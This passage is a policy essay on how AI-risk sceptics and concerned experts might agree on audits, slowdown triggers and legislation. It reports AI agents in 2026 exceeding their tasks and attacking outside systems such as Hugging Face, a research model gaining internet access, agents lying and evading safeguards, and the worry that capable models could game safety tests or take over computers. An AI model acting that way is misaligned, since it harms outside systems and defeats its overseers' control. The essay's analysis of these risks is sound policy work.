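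Cotra thinks AI could be different because the evidence is arriving so quickly. People no longer argue about whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them work unsupervised. Researchers also have thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards. She has in mind a fairly modest consensus, strong enough to justify serious technical standards without everyone agreeing on the probability of extinction.

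She has doubts of her own, because she expects the evidence on AI risk to remain much weaker than the evidence that smoking causes cancer, and thinks there is a serious chance that science's cautious standards will be fatal in this case. Researchers also struggle to keep up with new AI tools. In one METR experiment, AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow programmers down slightly. When METR tried to test tools from late 2025, the experiment no longer worked because some programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their normal tasks without AI.

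Events since 2023 support Cotra's claim that questions about AI can be settled quickly, but they also show that the answers may barely change either side's estimate of the risk. The institute had asked whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and its proof with AI in November 2026 settled the question years early. The sceptics had given AI a 20% chance of succeeding, and the concerned side 10%. But the median sceptic's estimate of the risk was about 0.1% whatever the answer, and the concerned median was 20% instead of 24% if AI succeeded.

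The incidents of 2026, in which companies' AI agents went beyond their tasks and attacked outside systems, are closer to what the sceptics said they wanted to see. They partly match another of the institute's questions, about whether developers would try to disable or destroy an expensive AI system after it sought power, for instance by hacking without instructions. Pausing development for a while is not clearly the same as disabling a system, so the two sides could disagree about whether this has happened. If it has, the sceptics' median estimate would be only 0.2%.

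The METR question is even harder to settle from incidents, because it requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three abilities. One sceptic, James, also said in advance that a yes might not worry him, because the abilities might be very weak and people would probably respond by strengthening their safeguards.

Surveys from 2026 suggest growing concern, but they don't show that sceptics have changed their minds. The researcher survey that Sandle reported in November was about policy, while the earlier one by the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation was about people's greatest worry, so the difference in results doesn't show a trend. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They chose to sign, so they may not be typical of their colleagues.

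*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security leaders, comes closer to measuring change. Its lead author says many respondents had needed to update their predictions in the previous few months. That could mean they expected faster progress, greater danger or both. The survey also closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of frontier models.

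Some of the remaining disagreement is about how people will react to such incidents. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute found optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt. But some forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Governments' responses to the incidents of 2026 will provide evidence about that expectation, and both sides can observe those responses without first agreeing on how dangerous the AI systems were.

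### What an organization gets without agreement

A funder of a project like the institute's should not expect the two sides to end up with similar probabilities, but it can learn which research to avoid. The median participant on each side said their estimate would stay the same if American economic growth averaged at least 4% a year until 2030, or if the government required companies to test AI systems before deployment. More precise forecasts of either would have other uses but would do little to settle this dispute.

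Joint work can also show that people who give very different probabilities of catastrophe want similar policies. One sceptic, Gus, wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity. In the safeguard example, someone who estimates a 1% chance should buy the safeguard if they value the loss from a catastrophe at more than 200 units instead of 100. A legislature that heard only the two probabilities would not know that some of the sceptics might vote for the safeguard.

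The project also left a written record of what would change people's minds. If METR reports the three abilities, the institute can ask the sceptics who said they would then raise their estimates tenfold whether they have done so. Some may have good reasons not to, perhaps because the abilities turned out to be as weak as James expected. But they will have to explain why they haven't raised their estimates as they said in 2023 they would, and a regulator can judge whether the explanation is convincing.

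## How much can both sides support, and can the rest wait?

A sceptic who considers a 1% risk high may want much the same policies as someone who fears the risk is 25%. An organization could therefore act on the policies that both sides support and put off the rest until the evidence improves. That will be enough only if the shared policies do a lot of good and the other decisions can safely wait.

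### A joint statement by rivals

The best-known attempt to find this common ground is *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended the CSET workshop in July 2025. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote the first draft of the article, and the other five revised it until they were satisfied.

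Both sides agreed that AI would mostly remain a tool until "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and more cheaply. Until then, automating parts of AI research would speed it up, though not dramatically. They thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still fail at booking a flight. In early 2029, people would probably still do most jobs, and AI would not be able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* team only barely agreed with this forecast for 2029, because their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

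Some of these forecasts are already out of date. By July 2026, AI was making breakthroughs in mathematics, as an OpenAI employee noted when signing *Pacing the Frontier*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were acting as more than tools. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Outsiders can't fully check that claim, but it contradicts the forecast of a modest speed-up.

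The shared policies don't depend on those forecasts. All six wanted developers to publish their safety measures and explain why they believe their systems are safe. They also wanted independent audits of models during and after training, and stronger protection for whistleblowers. They agreed that governments should build the expertise to follow the industry and should watch for companies making very rapid progress in secret. They opposed giving current AI systems autonomous control over critical systems such as data centres and nuclear weapons.

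Narayanan and Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team can both support audits today, though for partly different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor think that even if nobody learns how to make AI reliably share human values, people can control it by other means. The *AI 2027* team expects those other means to fail once AI becomes much more capable than people. The two groups would therefore disagree about how much a good audit should reassure anyone about a superhuman system.

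### Why the shared policies are cheap

In the safeguard example, the sceptical side should give up no more than 0.12 units, even for a measure that removed the whole risk of catastrophe. The concerned side would give up as many as 20 units.

Suppose audits cost 0.1 units and remove 5% of the risk. The concerned side would expect them to prevent 1 unit of loss, ten times their cost, while sceptics would expect them to prevent only 0.006. Sceptics should therefore support the audits only if the other benefits, such as catching security flaws that criminals could use, are worth at least 0.094 units. Most of the policies in the joint statement have such benefits. An organization that wants sceptics' support should ask what a measure would achieve if no catastrophe were coming, because that may matter more to sceptics than the measure's effect on the risk.

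Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the two sides can find a middle ground in their beliefs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they argue that each worldview is a coherent account of how technology affects society, and that someone who mixes the two may contradict themselves. If their own view is wrong, they expect it to be entirely wrong rather than slightly off. They think common ground on policy matters more than shared beliefs, but warn that even the easier shared policies will be very hard to put into practice.

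RAND researchers Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) looked for common ground in goals in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*. They argue that to benefit from AI, humanity needs a way for people to live alongside it while keeping real control over their future, and enough stability between rival powers to make that possible. Yuan (2026), a research assistant at Fudan University who introduced the paper to Chinese readers, was most struck by its argument that the United States and China both want to avoid losing the power to determine their own futures.

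Hardly anyone would reject those goals, which makes them less useful for a legislature choosing between two bills. Someone who wants to slow AI down can say that a slower pace preserves human control, and an opponent can answer that losing the race to a rival would end that control. The joint statement is more useful to the legislature because legislators can write an audit requirement into law.

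### How much has become law

States have begun to pass such laws. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), California's SB 53 has required published safety frameworks, whistleblower protections and incident reports within 15 days since January 2026. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

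Neither California's law nor New York's requires the regular independent audits that the joint statement called for. Illinois passed the first state law requiring them, but the first audits will be in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. California and New York also haven't banned AI from controlling critical systems. The law has therefore gone furthest in requiring companies to provide information, which costs them relatively little.

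Congress has done less. In 2025 some politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI without passing federal rules to replace the state ones. Michael Parekh (2026), in his newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, notes that President Trump later signed an order to curtail state AI laws, but that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive bill, which would need the president's signature. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about the easy policies has held up well so far.

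Amodei, who had supported transparency laws, concluded earlier in 2026 that these laws and other measures meant to keep options open "are not enough". When a company publishes a safety framework, outsiders can see what it intends to do, but no one gains the power to stop the company if the framework is inadequate.

### Slowing down

The policies both sides support mostly concern what outsiders know about AI. The two sides disagree about slowing its development, which would be expensive and, some people fear, hard to undo.

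In July 2026, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A sceptic could accept developing the tools as a modest precaution, although someone who distrusts governments may worry that officials will use them once they have them.

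In September, Amodei went further, arguing that an extra year or two would now be useful because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong. He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

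*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) then set out five principles for legislation. The details below come from that essay, Parekh, and *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

| Amodei's principle | What the 2025 joint statement contains |
|---|---|
| Risk assessments, including for models that only the company itself uses | Similar: developers should explain why they believe their systems are safe |
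| Outside testing, with government power to block a release or a training run | Support for testing, but nothing on blocking |
| Evaluators inside companies with access like an employee's | Similar: regular audits during training |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps to build the next | Nothing |
| Government power to hold back models whose abilities outrun their safeguards | Nothing |

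The two sides stop agreeing when a policy would give the government the power to stop something. Part of the reason is that Narayanan and Kapoor think AI causes harm when people deploy it, not while companies develop it, so they think governments should worry less about the speed of development. Concerned experts fear that a model could escape or attack other systems before its release. Both groups can want an auditor to inspect an unreleased model, but the concerned side has much more reason to let the auditor's findings halt the model's training.

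David Sacks, who built the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, called the November plan regulatory capture, a way for established companies to use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. One of his reasons, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), is that a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ computing operations is about a hundredth of the figure for leading models. The rules could therefore also burden much smaller developers. This is a good objection to that cutoff, but legislators could answer it by choosing a higher one.

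Sacks also told the leading companies in September that they could slow down without anyone's permission. But a company that slows down alone bears all the disadvantages, while its rivals' models may be just as dangerous. Amodei adds that some agreements between companies would face legal obstacles without government support.

Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed safety rules. The two men therefore agree on more than their public dispute suggests, but they disagree about whether liability is enough. Liability gives a company a strong reason to prevent harms it might have to pay for. It works much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the company, and it would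 not work at all if no courts were left to enforce it.

Some people who want strong regulation distrust Amodei's plan too. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and questioned whether the industry should police itself. An independent agency would address much of that concern. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders called for limits on AI's capabilities on the same day in November as Amodei, but proposed no role for government.

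Other opponents fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, warned about China when he rejected a moratorium in September, as Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29*. If Chinese companies carried on, the most capable models might come from a country whose safety rules Americans could not influence. Amodei opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he supports controls on exports of advanced chips to China.

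The disagreement is partly about the size of the American lead, because a three-month slowdown would use up a quarter of a one-year lead but all of a three-month lead. Better estimates of the lead could help some people agree on pacing without changing anyone's view of the catastrophe risk. They would not persuade someone who wants the largest possible lead for military reasons.

People also disagree about whether AI development could restart after a long stop. The LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which a pause would probably end. On that view, a pause could deprive humanity of the benefits of superintelligence for a very long time. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely because people would not forget about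 such a valuable technology. Neither has direct evidence about an industry-wide pause. Wolajacy's argument is stronger against a pause of several years than against a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The concerned side is also divided. Geoffrey Irving calls for a pause now in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), while Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), considers even the standards Anthropic wants others to match "woefully inadequate". Even if a legislature passed all five of Amodei's principles, some of the most worried experts would still be dissatisfied.

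### Agreeing now on when to stop

A trigger can win support from people who would not vote for a slowdown today. Sceptics can sign because they expect that nothing beyond the preparations will be required, and people who are concerned can sign because they expect the restriction to take effect when it is needed.

A trigger can appeal to both sides even when they agree on the risk. It therefore doesn't have to be a bet on different beliefs, which earlier looked like a poor basis for a deal because at least one side must be mistaken. In the earlier numerical example, both sides prefer the trigger scheme to a coin toss between the safeguard and nothing, and they would still prefer it if they agreed on the risk, however high or low.

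The hard part is choosing which event should be the trigger. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade. This commitment is unusually clear, but the event would make a poor trigger because the concerned side wants to act before it happens. They also think that people may not know, even after the fact, whether anyone has built AGI.

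The concerned side needs a trigger based on capabilities, which laboratory tests can measure early, but sceptics may not accept a test result as a reason to act. Narayanan and Kapoor write that a new breakthrough should not make anyone doubt their view, since they expect slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. Sceptics are most likely to be convinced by real-world effects, which arrive later.

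A project by Narayanan and Kapoor may narrow this gap. They plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents have crossed the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields. They think crossing a threshold is necessary for such effects but not always sufficient. Sceptics would still find it harder to dismiss a warning from a test built by two prominent critics of superintelligence forecasts. A law could require closer inspection when agents cross a threshold, and a halt only if real incidents follow.

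Policymakers have begun to discuss possible warning signs. In January 2026 the Federation of American Scientists (2026) described a meeting on signs of more general and autonomous AI, and on "no-regrets" steps the government could take in the meantime. The two members of Congress named in its summary are both Democrats, so the meeting is weak evidence on whether a trigger could win support from both parties.

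What happens by default matters as much as the event chosen as a trigger. Under an ordinary trigger, companies continue until somebody finds a danger. In November, OpenAI's leaders instead proposed shared limits on AI's capabilities that would rise only as companies proved their safeguards. If tests are inconclusive, development continues under an ordinary trigger but stops under OpenAI's proposal. Many tests will be inconclusive in a worldview disagreement, so the two sides may argue harder about the default than about the threshold.

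### Will the warning come in time?

Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, doubts that waiting for evidence can work. He argues that several basic disputes about AI safety will remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50%, without claiming precision, and expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to determine the outcome.

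One reason comes from Tom Reed's write-up of an interview with Irving. AI companies have plausible plans for keeping their systems safe, but all the evidence for those plans comes from models that are still worse than people in important respects. A model that surpasses people in those respects might behave differently and be better at recognizing and passing safety tests, so the first clear sign of danger could come from a system that nobody can stop.

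That argument is strongest for the final question, whether people can control superhuman AI. But people can get useful warnings without answering that question. The Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did little economic damage, yet Amodei named it as one of two reasons he changed his mind about slowing down. Supporters of triggers hope for early, low-damage warnings like this one.

There may not be much time to legislate after a warning. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. New York's RAISE Act takes effect about a year after the governor signed it. If Amodei is right, a legislature that starts drafting after the warning will probably finish too late, while one that has already passed a law with a trigger could act within days.

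Irving's risk estimate is also high enough that he doesn't need the argument about late warnings. At a 50% risk, the safeguard in the earlier example does better than the trigger scheme even if every warning arrives in time. The argument matters more for someone who puts the risk at 2% or 5% and would choose a trigger only if it were likely to work.

### Will anyone stop?

A warning is useful only if people act on it, and they may have strong reasons not to. By the time a trigger occurs, a company may have spent billions on the model, and a government may believe that a rival country is close behind.

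OpenAI has shown that a leading AI company will sometimes pause training. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI was pausing for two weeks some of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

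OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes what the company changed during its 11-day pause. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI resumed work after making these improvements, which is some evidence against the fear that any pause will become permanent. However, 11 days at one company is a much easier test than a long pause across the industry, because investors had little reason to leave.

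OpenAI's pauses are also weaker evidence that companies would honour a trigger, because OpenAI decided for itself when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again. Nobody could say that it had kept or broken a promise. According to Parekh, it disclosed the September pause at the end of November, about two months after the pause ended. It also had a second incident within weeks of its August pause, so stopping once had not fixed the problem.

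Evaluators inside the companies would make it easier to check whether a company had really stopped. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that bank regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic has begun working with some of these evaluators. According to Parekh, Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting new models help build later ones. Both commitments are voluntary, and Anthropic could abandon them if its rivals pulled ahead. Amodei therefore wants Congress to require every company to follow such rules.

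Governments may not act either. LEAP's panel gave a 50% chance that a major government will restrict the release of an AI model by 2030. That forecast also depends on whether anything happens to justify a restriction, so it isn't an estimate of how often governments would honour a trigger. But it suggests that a legislature shouldn't assume an executive will act just because it has the power to.

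A trigger works only if the warning comes in time and someone acts on it, so its reliability is the product of the two probabilities. If warnings come in time 80% of the time and people act on half of those, the trigger works 40% of the time. In the earlier example, the trigger scheme would then be the best choice only if the risk were between about 1.1% and 2.5%, compared with 0.44% to 16% if it never failed. Making a restriction automatic, so that officials have to vote to lift it rather than to impose it, could therefore improve the scheme as much as better tests would.

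Some of the work has to be done before the warning comes. Evaluators need access before they can notice that a model has crossed a threshold, and an agency needs legal authority before it can order a company to stop. Sceptics may fear that officials will abuse that authority or never give it up. Amodei proposes a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions. A legislature could go further by naming the event that allows a halt and having the halt end on a set date unless legislators vote to renew it.
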